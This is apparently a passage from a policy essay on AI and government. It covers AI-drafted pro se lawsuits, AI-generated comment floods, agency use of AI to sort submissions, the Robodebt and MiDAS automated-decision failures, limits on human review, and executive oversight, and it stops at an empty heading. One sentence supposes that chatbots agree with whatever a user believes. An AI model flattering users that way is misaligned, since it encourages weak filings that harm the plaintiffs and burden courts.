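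The self-represented share rose most in civil rights cases, from 28.16 to 35.60 percent, and in a mixed category called "other statutory", from 11.23 to 19.51 percent. It barely changed in intellectual property cases and fell in immigration cases.

Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 6,423 cases a quarter after the release, up from 4,152, while filings by plaintiffs with lawyers fell slightly. Total filings rose by only 2.9 percent. A rise that small would matter little to a court with time to spare, but the new cases may well take more work than the ones they replaced. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found a similar rise in self-representation, and 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* reports that they found these cases "heavier", with more motions for a judge to decide.

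Court records don't show who used AI, so Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of it in 12,842 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) from the two categories with the largest increases. Cohen-Sasson measured how even the sentences were in length, how often the text used words typical of AI writing, and how varied the vocabulary was, then flagged a complaint if its average ranking on the three measures was above the 75th percentile. Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT, so the study subtracted the share of complaints that would have been flagged in earlier years. The net increase was 13.9 percentage points among freely drafted complaints and 4.3 points among those written on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI prose.

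The share of flagged complaints rose almost in step with ChatGPT's user numbers, but anything else that grew steadily over those three years would have done the same. The growing overlap between the three signs is more convincing evidence of chatbot use. The share of complaints that scored high on all three rose from 2.08 to 8.31 percent. The measure still can't identify which individuals used a chatbot, and it misses people who asked one for advice but wrote the complaint themselves.

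The flagged complaints looked more professional but did worse. They had a median of about 6 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. Among concluded cases with freely drafted complaints, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged ones and 53.6 percent of the rest. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints also won slightly less often when a case reached a clear judgment, but there were only 47 such cases, with about three wins, too few to compare.

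Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons for the higher dismissal rate. Federal judges want specific facts that make a claim plausible, and a chatbot can add citations more easily than facts. Easier drafting may also lead people to file weak cases they would once have dropped, especially if the chatbot agrees with whatever the user believes. Timing could explain part of the gap. The study could only count finished cases, and flagged complaints tend to be more recent because they became more common over time. A recent case that has already finished is likely to be one that a court dismissed quickly.

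The study doesn't show that AI caused the rise in self-representation. It compares two periods that differed in other ways, not plaintiffs assigned to use a chatbot with plaintiffs assigned to go without one. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* makes the same objection to Shah and Levy, who attribute the rise to AI more directly. Shah and Levy's study covers many of the same cases as Cohen-Sasson's, so their agreement confirms the increase but not its cause. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes one critic, Tashea, who points to rising consumer debt and notes that self-represented filings also grew by nearly 13 percent between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession.

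Hardship probably explains some of the increase, but the recent rise is much steeper. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 27,370 self-represented suits in 2023 and 41,490 in 2025, a rise of 52 percent. The growth is most obvious in simple cases such as consumer credit disputes and foreclosures. Either hardship or AI could explain this, because people in debt bring these cases and chatbots are good at drafting them. Asking a sample of plaintiffs why they sued and whether they used AI would help more than analyzing the same records again.

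### Comment campaigns

Regulators received mass comments before chatbots existed. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Broughel cites an investigation by New York's attorney general, which concluded that nearly 18 million were fabricated. New York later fined companies involved in the fabrication, and Techdirt criticized the fines as far too small in *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023).

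Comments on most other federal rules go through the website regulations.gov. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, found that the site published about 279,000 comments on rules a year between 2008 and 2015, and 1.52 million a year between 2016 and 2025. The second period began almost seven years before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't explain all of the growth. Most rules still attract little attention, and much of the total comes from a few rules that advocacy groups campaign on.

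The best-documented recent campaign took place in Southern California, where the regional air quality agency proposed fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters to discourage people from buying them. The agency usually gets about five comments or fewer on an item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing this plan. In June 2025 its board rejected the plan 7 to 5. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. Agency staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them.

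Five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the emails were fake, and the investigation couldn't establish how CiviClick had used AI. The headline also overstates the evidence about the vote. Insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, but nearly 40 local governments also opposed the plan, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any penalties on gas appliances in court. State lawmakers have asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). "Astroturf" means fake grassroots support.

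Other suspicious comments may not have involved AI. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) describes a Bloomberg check of nearly 12,000 comments supporting a proposed rule on retirement accounts. Some were in the names of dead people, but nobody has shown that AI wrote the comments.

Until September 2026, a single comment on Regulations.gov could make opposition look overwhelming. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that anyone who attached a file to a comment could say that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the website added that number to its public count. In a test, they raised one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules, when the real number was a little over 164,000. The General Services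 Administration, which runs the site, has since removed the question about how many people a comment represents.

Faked comment counts should matter less in federal rulemaking than they did in California. Marcum and Paine point out that the law requires agencies to consider what comments argue, but not how many they receive. But elected board members have good reason to care how many people are angry.

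### Comments as lemons

Making comments easier to write also affects the ones that contain real arguments. Broughel compares the problem to economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", where lemons are bad used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only the price of an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so they leave the market, the average gets worse, and buyers offer even less.

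Writing a detailed comment on a proposed rule used to take enough work to deter many people who had nothing useful to say. Suppose an agency gets 100 detailed comments, 60 of them useful, and has time to read them all. People then use AI to submit 900 more that look just as good but contain nothing new. If staff still read only 100, chosen at random, they will find about 6 useful ones. If a company pays engineers to write a comment, there is now only a one in ten chance that anyone will read it. Some companies will stop paying for comments, and the share of useful ones will fall further.

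The comparison has limits. A car buyer discovers a hidden fault only after paying, but an official can check a calculation in a comment without knowing who sent it. Officials also can't ignore all the comments without risking losing in court. The danger is greatest where a claim takes much longer to check than to make, as with a company's account of its own costs.

The old filter was also unfair. Broughel acknowledges that the biggest regulated companies have long dominated the process, and that some flood agencies with technical material that smaller groups can't afford to answer. A town that knows its water supply well but has no lawyer can now use AI to write a competent comment. If good prose no longer shows that a sender is serious, officials could look for signs that are still hard to fake, such as original measurements or a named expert who will answer questions.

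### Using AI to read submissions

Governments have begun using AI to process the surge of AI-written text they receive. Officials introduced AI tools for this reason in 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. Most of the tools handle a single step of the processing. Some classify responses to UK consultations on local development plans as positive or negative, and others check Brazilian disability benefit claims for fake medical certificates.

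Sorting comments automatically can save a lot of reading, but even a small error rate may be serious. Suppose 200 out of 100,000 comments raise a point that the agency has to answer, and a tool finds 95 percent of those but wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. Staff then read about 2,200 comments instead of 100,000, but they never see 10 of the comments they have to answer. That would be an excellent result for gauging public opinion, but it may not be good enough for a US regulation, because a court can strike down a rule over one unanswered comment.

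The risk is much lower if software only groups identical letters, because a person can read one copy of each. Officials could also read a random sample of the comments that the tool rejected. In this example, though, only about one rejected comment in 10,000 is important, so a sample of a few hundred would probably contain none. Sampling would reveal a tool that fails badly, but not one that occasionally misses an important comment.

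People comment for reasons besides giving an agency information. Corcoran (2023) identifies four purposes of the comment process: accuracy, accountability (including review by courts), democratic legitimacy and "the right to be taken seriously". Using AI to read comments might improve accuracy by finding a technical point that tired staff would miss. It seems less likely to satisfy the right to be taken seriously if no official looks at the result.

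AI replies make this problem harder to detect. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, warns that an agency could use AI to send more individual and detailed answers than ever, even though nobody at the agency had read even the best comments in full. Because detailed replies took so long to write, they used to be good evidence that officials had considered an argument. They are losing that value, as detailed comments are.

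AI could also help agencies answer requests for government records. *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches 'radical transparency' website* (Robles, 2026) reports that the US Department of Health and Human Services is testing AI on requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The department wants to answer more efficiently, but wrongly releasing information is harder to correct than wrongly withholding it. Someone who wrongly gets a blacked-out page can appeal, but the department can't take back a patient's medical details once the software has released them. It would be safer to start by using AI to find the relevant records and have staff decide whether to release them.

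### Fees, identity checks and filing limits

A government can also make it harder to file a submission. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had done so in 14 of the 84 cases. Australia considered bringing back fees for information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from submitting comments on energy policy. These measures work quickly and need little new technology, so they are tempting once a backlog has formed. They also deter people who are poor or struggle with computers, whether or not their requests are justified.

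In February 2026, for example, the CFPB added several pages of warnings to its complaint website, telling people not to complain about a credit reporting company before disputing the matter with the company. According to the Consumer Federation of America, the warnings appear even to people complaining about a mortgage, who have to agree to legal statements before they can continue. National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* reports that debt collection complaints had nearly doubled in a year, and that nearly half involved debts people said they didn't owe. The warnings may cause an elderly person with a real complaint to give up, while a fraudster with an AI assistant can click through them in seconds.

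Fees also have a mixed record. Suing in a US federal court costs $405, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*, but self-represented suits still rose sharply. Courts can waive the fee for people who can't afford it, but Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent, so most of the additional plaintiffs seem to have paid. A fee high enough to stop them would also keep out many people with good cases.

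Identity checks are better suited to fake comments. If the Southern California agency had asked each sender to confirm their email, it would have caught messages sent in the names of people who knew nothing about them. Verified identities would also let an office limit how many requests one person can make without restricting everyone else. But a check shows only that a real person sent the message, not that they wrote it. It also does nothing about a 4,000-page letter, which calls for a page limit or a structured form. Schmitz and colleagues found that South Korea had responded to problems in its online civil courts with a service for checking whether case numbers are genuine, which removes one common AI mistake with almost no burden on honest users.

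### Whether faster service brings more requests

If AI lets an office work faster, more people may find it worth applying. Suppose the office in the table receives 95 cases a week and AI raises its capacity from 100 to 120. The average time should fall from 8 working hours to 1.6. But if the better service attracts another 20 cases a week, the average goes back up to 8 hours, although the office helps 20 more people each week.

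There is good evidence that people ask for more when asking is easier. Schmitz and colleagues cite a study of Boston, where an app for reporting problems to the city led to 33 percent more reports. Making a pothole easier to report is different from filling it faster, but speed could have a similar effect because waiting also discourages requests. A small claim, for example, may not be worth making if the answer takes two years.

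Speed can also reduce demand. People who get a quick answer don't need to write again to ask what happened to their first letter. Someone who appeals only to put off paying a debt gains less if the court decides within a month. The overall effect probably differs between services, and a government could measure it by introducing a faster system in some offices before others and comparing how many new cases they receive.

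More requests aren't necessarily bad. Imagine that 100 people sue without a lawyer and 8 of them win. AI then leads another 55 to sue with weaker cases, and 2 of them win. The success rate falls from 8 percent to about 6.5, but two more people get what the law owes them, and a judge has to handle 53 more losing cases. Whether that is worth it depends mostly on how quickly the court can recognise a hopeless case and how much longer everyone else has to wait.

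Benefits agencies face a more direct cost, because many budgets assume that some eligible people will never apply. Schmitz and colleagues note that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its forecasts on past claim numbers. If chatbots help the remaining eligible people to claim, the department would have to pay out more, and faster processing would mean paying sooner. The government would then have to find more money or ask parliament to cut the benefit, a choice it could avoid while difficult forms kept claims down.

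## Deciding individual cases and correcting mistakes

Faster processing also lets an agency make more mistakes before anyone notices. A benefits office that works from a faulty rule will get cases wrong every week until somebody finds the fault. The total damage is

wrong decisions = *n* × *e* × *w*,

where *n* is the number of decisions a week, *e* is the share that the fault makes wrong, and *w* is the number of weeks until someone finds it.

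An office that decides 400 cases a week and gets 5 percent of them wrong makes 1,000 wrong decisions in 50 weeks. If software raises its output to 20,000 cases a week and the error rate stays the same, it makes 50,000 wrong decisions in that time. To keep the total at 1,000, the office would have to find and fix the cause of the errors within one week.

A faster office might find its faults sooner, because 1,000 wrong decisions a week produce more complaints than 20 do. If a fault were always discovered after the same number of complaints, speed would make no difference to the total number of wrong decisions. But someone also has to act on the complaints, so *w* runs until the office stops making the bad decisions, which can be years after it first hears about them.

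### Robodebt

Australian law bases welfare payments on what a person earned in each fortnight. Since 1991 the Department of Human Services had compared the income people declared with tax records, which often gave only a total for the year. The scheme the media named Robodebt began with pilots in 2015. It divided the yearly total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's income for each one.

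A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for six months, A$13,000 in total, then lose the job and claim benefits for six months while earning nothing. Averaging spreads the A$13,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$500 each. The student then seems to have hidden A$500 of income in every fortnight on benefits, and to owe the government money, although every declaration was true.

The department had used averaging before, but only as a last resort. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues write in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* that a compliance officer would first ask the person for payslips and, if that failed, use legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Under Robodebt, the person had to find the old pay figures and enter them online, and the software used averaging if they didn't.

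A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints much of its overview. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the letters asked about income from up to five years earlier. Staff left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters to push people online. Many former claimants had moved and never got a letter. By January 27, 2017, 76 percent of the people who had used the online system had debts that came from averaging.

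Officers had been able to investigate about 20,000 cases a year. The new system sent out about that many letters a week. The error rate probably rose with the volume, because officers had picked the cases with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. In the hundreds of thousands of weaker cases that remained, a discrepancy was less likely to mean that the person owed anything.

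Officials had many chances to find and fix the fault, as the royal commission's overview shows:

| Date | Warning or check | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The 2015 proposal to cabinet didn't mention averaging |
| 2015 | Only about 40 percent of people in the pilots made contact | The department launched the full online system in September 2016 without a proper evaluation |
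| December 2016 to January 2017 | News reports and a welfare organisation described wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, judged the debts accurate | Ministers cited the finding as proof that the scheme was legal |
| By mid-2018 | Members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt | The department corrected those cases and went on averaging in others |
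| August 2018 | Outside lawyers said in draft advice that the law didn't permit averaging | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt | The government stopped relying on it alone in November 2019 |

The Ombudsman's check failed partly because officials misled the investigators. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled them and that another misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal. It also says that the department paused the system in January 2017 and resumed it after the Ombudsman's report. This is hard to reconcile with the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, from a Senate inquiry, which says that about 20,000 letters a week went out until March.

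Appeals helped the people who brought them but didn't correct the same mistake for others. The tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, so someone with an identical debt couldn't learn that another person had won. When a woman named Masterton took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

The press exposed the problem with Australia's Robodebt scheme within about four months of its full launch, but the government took almost three more years to stop. By late January 2017, the online system had given 99,404 people debts calculated by averaging their income. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) puts the final number at about 433,000 people, from whom the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion. Some of those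 debts came from earlier, manual versions of the scheme, but most of the roughly 330,000 people not in the January 2017 count probably received theirs after the fault was public knowledge.

In 2020 the government promised to repay the approximately A$751 million it had collected from 381,000 people. It settled a class action for A$112 million in 2021. The royal commission then uncovered evidence about what officials had known, and in June 2026 Beach approved another A$475 million in compensation. The scheme's administrator expects to pay the last individual claims by the end of July 2028, nearly 12 years after the online system's full launch.

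### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan had made a similar mistake a little earlier. From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and set penalties. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of its review of 62,784 of these cases. The agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 that an investigator had handled.

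MiDAS handled only about 650 cases a week, far fewer than Robodebt, but about 70 percent of its findings were wrong, or about 44,000 in total. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) gives a higher error rate of 93 percent, which seems to come from an earlier and smaller round of checks. A reversal didn't always mean that the person owed nothing. According to the agency, most of these people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat.

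Averaging wages was again the main cause of the reversed decisions. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the first 6,872 reversals among cases that staff had worked on. In 72 percent of them, the agency had spread someone's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that the person had worked during weeks when they claimed benefits. Staff involvement hadn't removed the error, perhaps because staff were following the same rule as the computer.

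Michigan stopped the automatic findings after 22 months, sooner than Australia did, but compensation was almost as slow. The class action began in 2015 (Michigan Attorney General, 2022). The state fought it until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled for the claimants in the summer of 2022, then settled that October for $20 million (Michigan Public, 2022). Some people it had wrongly accused weren't eligible for a share. In 2017, the agency had separately begun refunding more than $20.8 million.

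Neither Robodebt nor MiDAS used modern AI. Robodebt's central calculation was an average, and MiDAS applied rules that people had written. That made the damage easier to trace, because anyone who understood the averaging could list the cases it affected. A language model might misread one payslip and read the next correctly, so an agency would have to reopen the cases to know which were wrong. But a careful agency could also use a model to search payslips for evidence against a debt before claiming it.

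The administrative mistakes could easily happen again, even with better software. Both agencies treated income estimates as fact in thousands of cases before checking whether the estimates were right. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the royal commission's view that "removing the human element" was "a key factor in the harm it did". Michigan's 44 percent figure is a reason to ask how many of the mistakes staff would have caught.

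### How many cases a person can check

Reviewers can properly review every case only if *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of cases that need review each week, *L* is the number of hours each takes to review properly, and *C* is the total number of hours the reviewers have each week. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, sets out this limit and predicts that AI will raise *V* much faster than hiring and training can raise *C*.

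*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) gives a realistic value of *L* from a state that timed its staff as they checked cases for SNAP, the US food benefit for low-income households. Experienced caseworkers needed just under 5 minutes to check a case for income errors alone, and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. At 7.5 minutes per case, someone who spends 30 hours a week on reviews can check 240 cases, so 20,000 cases a week would take 84 people. If the agency had only 40, they would have 3.6 minutes per case.

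Reviewers make more mistakes when they are rushed. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application when they are promoted. They then search less for prior art and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

The agency may not notice the decline. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 cases contain an error. Reviewers with enough time catch 80 percent, so they find 800 and miss 200. If they have to rush and catch only 40 percent, they find 400 and miss 600. A manager who counts the errors reviewers report would see the number fall by half and might conclude that the software had improved.

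Reviewers may also defer to the computer even when they have time to check its work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that this tendency, known as automation bias, persists with new AI tools, although its strength varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine tested online workers, who had little reason to care about the result, on unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing tasks close to their real jobs showed much weaker bias or none.

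Results among judges are mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports one experiment in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time, and other studies in which people often overrode the software. The 70 percent figure alone doesn't show how much the judges deferred, since they might have made many of the same decisions without the tool. It would be more useful to know what they did when the tool was wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a worrying experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

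*Better Together?* (2025) reports a more encouraging field experiment, in which child protection workers decided which reports of possible abuse to investigate and some could see an algorithm's risk score. It looked at children with the highest score, 20, whose cases workers decided not to investigate. These children went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers couldn't see the score, but only 0.1 above the control group's average when they could. The workers seem to have used the score to find the dangerous cases and their own knowledge to set aside others. Following the algorithm more closely would have brought no significant further benefit.

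AI can also make review faster and more accurate at the same time. In a default judgment, a court rules for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded, much as Robodebt assigned debts to people who didn't respond. Somebody should still check that the plaintiff's papers support the claim, for example by showing that the company suing owns the debt. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gave reviewers an AI assistant that pointed them to the relevant evidence and left the decision to them. Reviewers spent over 25 percent less time per requirement, and their accuracy rose by 6 percent, though the time saving was not statistically significant for two requirements, including ownership of the debt. The experiment was small, with 204 paired comparisons.

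Chohlas-Wood simulated a similar approach for SNAP. AI would compare the documents in each file with what the caseworker had entered and flag any mismatch before the state paid. A reviewer would need 5 minutes per flag. If 80 percent of flags are real and the reviewer corrects 80 percent of those, each correction takes about 8 minutes. Without flags, a reviewer has to search the file for errors. If searching each part of the file takes 10 minutes, one part in five contains an error, and the reviewer has a 50 percent chance of correcting any error there, each correction would take 100 minutes.

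Across the whole simulation, choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI flags. But Chohlas-Wood assumed the AI's accuracy instead of measuring it, and says its usefulness for this task is largely unproven. AI also can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file would show it. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. In Chohlas-Wood's combined design, reviewers look only at the flagged items in a flagged case, so any error the AI missed in that case goes uncorrected.

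Staff cuts reduce *C*, which is why Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026. His department runs the food benefits program SNAP, but he was talking about AI agents in government IT. Will reports that he would let agents run without a person only if the agency had a good risk management framework, had analysed its networks and kept a protected buffer zone around them.

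Those conditions would do little for benefit decisions. Network monitoring can catch an agent that opens a file without authorization, but a wrong refusal of benefits looks the same in a log as a correct one. Someone has to reopen the case to tell the difference. An agency without the resources to reopen every case can still reopen some, or decide fewer cases.

### Staged rollout, audits and appeals

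The formula at the start of this section also limits how many cases an agency should decide each week. If the agency is willing to risk *N* wrong decisions from a fault it hasn't found yet, it should decide no more than *N*/(*e* × *w*) cases a week. For example, an agency might accept 1,000 wrong decisions, think a bad fault could affect 5 percent of cases, and need ten weeks to notice and stop it. That agency should decide no more than 2,000 cases a week until it can react sooner.

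The department introduced Robodebt in stages, starting with pilots and then a limited release to about 1,000 people, but it went on to send 20,000 letters a week without properly evaluating the results. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2017) said better planning, testing and risk management could have reduced many of the problems. A staged rollout protects people only if someone has the authority to block the next stage and uses it when the results are bad.

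The developers of a chatbot for benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles had it tested in a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in real use, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. The chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40 percent on average, with the largest gains in difficult cases, but they tended to use it less over time. A one-day trial could have found the gain in accuracy, but finding the decline in use required a longer test.

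After the rollout, an agency can audit a random sample of cases, as SNAP already does. Every month, state auditors pick random households, go through their files again, interview them and collect new information. Each audit takes much longer than a 7.5-minute review, but far fewer cases need one.

Suppose an agency normally gets 5 percent of its decisions wrong and audits 200 a week, so it should find about 10 errors. If it raises the alarm at 16 or more, it will have a false alarm about once in 22 weeks. If the true error rate doubles to 10 percent, it has about an 86 percent chance of noticing in the first week. A sample of 200 works about equally well for 2,000 or 20,000 decisions a week, so auditing costs hardly rise as the agency speeds up, while the cost of reviewing every case would rise tenfold.

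A random sample can miss a fault that affects only a small group, such as people with two employers, so the agency should sample such groups more heavily. Auditors also need the right standard. In July 2017, Meers and colleagues, who worked for the Ombudsman, still called Robodebt's debts "accurate decisions" given the data that the department had. Auditors who checked only the department's arithmetic would have passed nearly every averaged debt. They needed to check each debt against the person's real fortnightly pay, as the law required.

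An audit also has to lead to action. From October 2027, states that get 6 percent or more of SNAP spending wrong will have to pay at least 5 percent of the cost of benefits. This is a strong incentive, but it works slowly, since the newest public audit records in November 2026 were from the 2024 fiscal year. The penalty could also hurt the people it should protect, because some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme to avoid the cost.

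An agency could act sooner by committing in advance to stop issuing automated decisions whenever the weekly audit passed a set error rate, and to restart only after someone outside the team had approved the repair. In Australia, the ministers and officials who could have stopped Robodebt were the ones defending it, and a binding rule would have made delay harder. A government can stop raising debts for a month with little harm, but if it stops paying benefits, people can't buy food. During a suspension, a payment system should therefore keep existing payments going and send new claims to staff, even if that means a queue.

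Appeals are necessary too, but they are a poor way to discover a fault. Of roughly 67,700 Michigan fraud cases, only 4,955, or about 7 percent, were resolved through an appeal. If the same share of people appealed elsewhere, an office making 20 wrong decisions a week would send a tribunal 1 or 2 new cases a week, and an office making 1,000 would send it 70. A government that multiplies its decisions by 50 should plan for something like 50 times as many appeals and pay for them from the savings, or the tribunal's backlog will keep growing.

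The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended cheaper measures. The agency would generally not collect a debt while the person disputed it, so a slow appeal would do less harm. It would explain its automated decisions in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules behind them. The new tribunal would publish important rulings, and officials would have to report them to senior staff. Had this happened during Robodebt, one successful appeal against averaging could have led the department to recheck every averaged debt, including those of people who never appealed.

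## Oversight by legislatures and courts of a faster executive

When officials won't correct their own mistakes, as happened with Robodebt, parliaments and courts are supposed to force them to. Both work slowly, partly on purpose. If AI helps ministries and agencies act several times faster while their overseers don't speed up, more government decisions will take effect before anyone outside the executive has examined them.

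### Why the branches work at different speeds

Democracies divide power among an executive that carries out the law, a legislature that makes it and courts that apply it to disputes. The thinkers behind this division expected the branches to work at different speeds. John Locke argued that a ruler must sometimes act without waiting for the law, such as by pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire. Montesquieu and the American Federalists also thought that one person could handle a crisis faster than an assembly. Legislatures and courts would take longer because they had to hear several sides first.

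Scheuerman (2004), in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*, argued that this arrangement suited an age of horses and buggies. News and money now travel almost instantly, so more problems seem to need an immediate answer, and governments hand them to the executive because it is designed to act quickly. The thoroughness of legislatures and courts, once their strength, becomes a handicap. An earlier essay, *Globalization and Exceptional Powers*, describes the result in the richer democracies, where parliaments lost influence during the twentieth century while executives gained broad and poorly defined powers to make law. Scheuerman (2024), in *Time and the Separation of Powers*, compares the separation of powers to finely tuned "clockwork" that society's faster pace disrupts.

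Scheuerman doesn't think executives are always quick. In *President Trump's 'Get it Done Faster' Emergency* (Verfassungsblog, 2019), he points out that the US executive is a huge organisation with many heads, and is often slow. His example is President Trump's declaration of an emergency to build a border wall, just after Congress had passed a budget without it. Trump said, "I didn't need to do this, but I'd rather do it much faster." There was no crisis that required speed, and the declaration was faster because it skipped the vote in Congress.

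Scheuerman argues that a faster society pushes decisions towards the executive. AI also makes the executive itself faster. The size of the bureaucracy used to slow presidents down, and software that can do the work of many officials removes some of that delay.

### Legal and political checks

Posner and Vermeule (2011), in *The Executive Unbound*, agree that power has moved to the executive but don't think anyone can move it back. The two law professors argue that economic policy is too complex, and national security too secret, for Congress and judges to supervise properly, especially when a decision is urgent. Harvard Law School's *New book by Vermeule and Posner* quotes Vermeule's prediction that the other branches will become "marginal actors" who complain but usually defer to the president. Posner and Vermeule don't expect this to end in dictatorship, because they think public opinion,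 the press and rival parties restrain a president better than any law does.

The book review *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* gives a counterexample from the 2008 financial crisis. On September 25, the Treasury and the central bank told congressional leaders that the two institutions had reached the limits of their legal authority to rescue the banks. The meeting ended in disarray, and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson knelt to beg House Speaker Nancy Pelosi for action. Congress passed a rescue law eight days later. The executive knew more than Congress and could move faster, but it still needed Congress to approve the money.

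There is also some evidence against relying on public opinion. During the pandemic, Lowande and Rogowski ran an experiment in a survey of more than 8,000 US adults (*Executive Power in Crisis*, 2021). They found no evidence that people judged a policy differently when the president imposed it alone instead of going through Congress. Voters may well punish a president for a policy they dislike, but if they don't care how it was made, public opinion can't replace a rule about who gets to decide.

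The pandemic allowed a much broader test of whether crises free executives from control. *The Bound Executive* (Ginsburg and Versteeg, 2020) surveyed government responses around the world, recording each response's legal basis, whether courts or the legislature had reviewed it, and whether regional or local governments had resisted it. The survey covered 106 countries, according to a blogger's summary of a draft (Darwinian Conservatism, *Emergency Powers During the Pandemic*, 2020). Over 90 percent of the world's constitutions provide for a state of emergency, but only 43 percent of the surveyed countries with such a clause had declared one. An early draft reported that 58 percent of the countries had relied on legislation. At least ten countries, all authoritarian, had acted with no clear legal basis.

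Several courts forced governments to seek legislative approval for pandemic measures. Kosovo's constitutional court required it for lockdown decrees that restricted people's rights, and Israel's Supreme Court required it for tracking infected people through their phones. Germany's constitutional court protected public gatherings where people kept their distance. Ginsburg and Versteeg, in *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive*, add that courts supervised the postponement of elections and sometimes ordered governments to do more against the virus.

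Other research on the same period is more pessimistic. *This time is different?* finds that the main predictor of whether a government declared an emergency was how much extra power was available, and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. *COVID-19, The Rule of Law and Democracy* describes executive overreach in many states, including an unconstitutional declaration of emergency by the Czech government. Courts can stop some governments that overreach, so these findings conflict with Ginsburg and Versteeg less than they seem to. But a survey that counts court interventions can't show how much abuse went unchallenged. *Expectations and Vietnam’s responses during COVID-19* objects that the survey treats resistance by local governments as a check, although local governments also have executive power and can misuse it.

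Legislatures may also react late and then go too far. All 50 US governors used sweeping emergency powers during the pandemic, and many state legislatures afterwards took away powers that governors had built up over generations. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, calls this a shortsighted overcorrection. If so, a legislature that reacts slowly can check the governor too little during one emergency and then leave the office too weak to handle the next.

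Ginsburg and Versteeg don't claim that their finding holds for every crisis. A pandemic develops slowly compared with a military attack, information about it is spread across the country, and the central government needs local ones to carry out its policy. These conditions give other institutions time and bargaining power, and automation could reduce both. A ministry that collects data centrally and carries out its decisions with software needs less cooperation from people who might object. The study is good evidence that courts and parliaments retain some power in an emergency, but weaker evidence that they could keep up with an automated executive.

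### The Pentagon's 30-day rule

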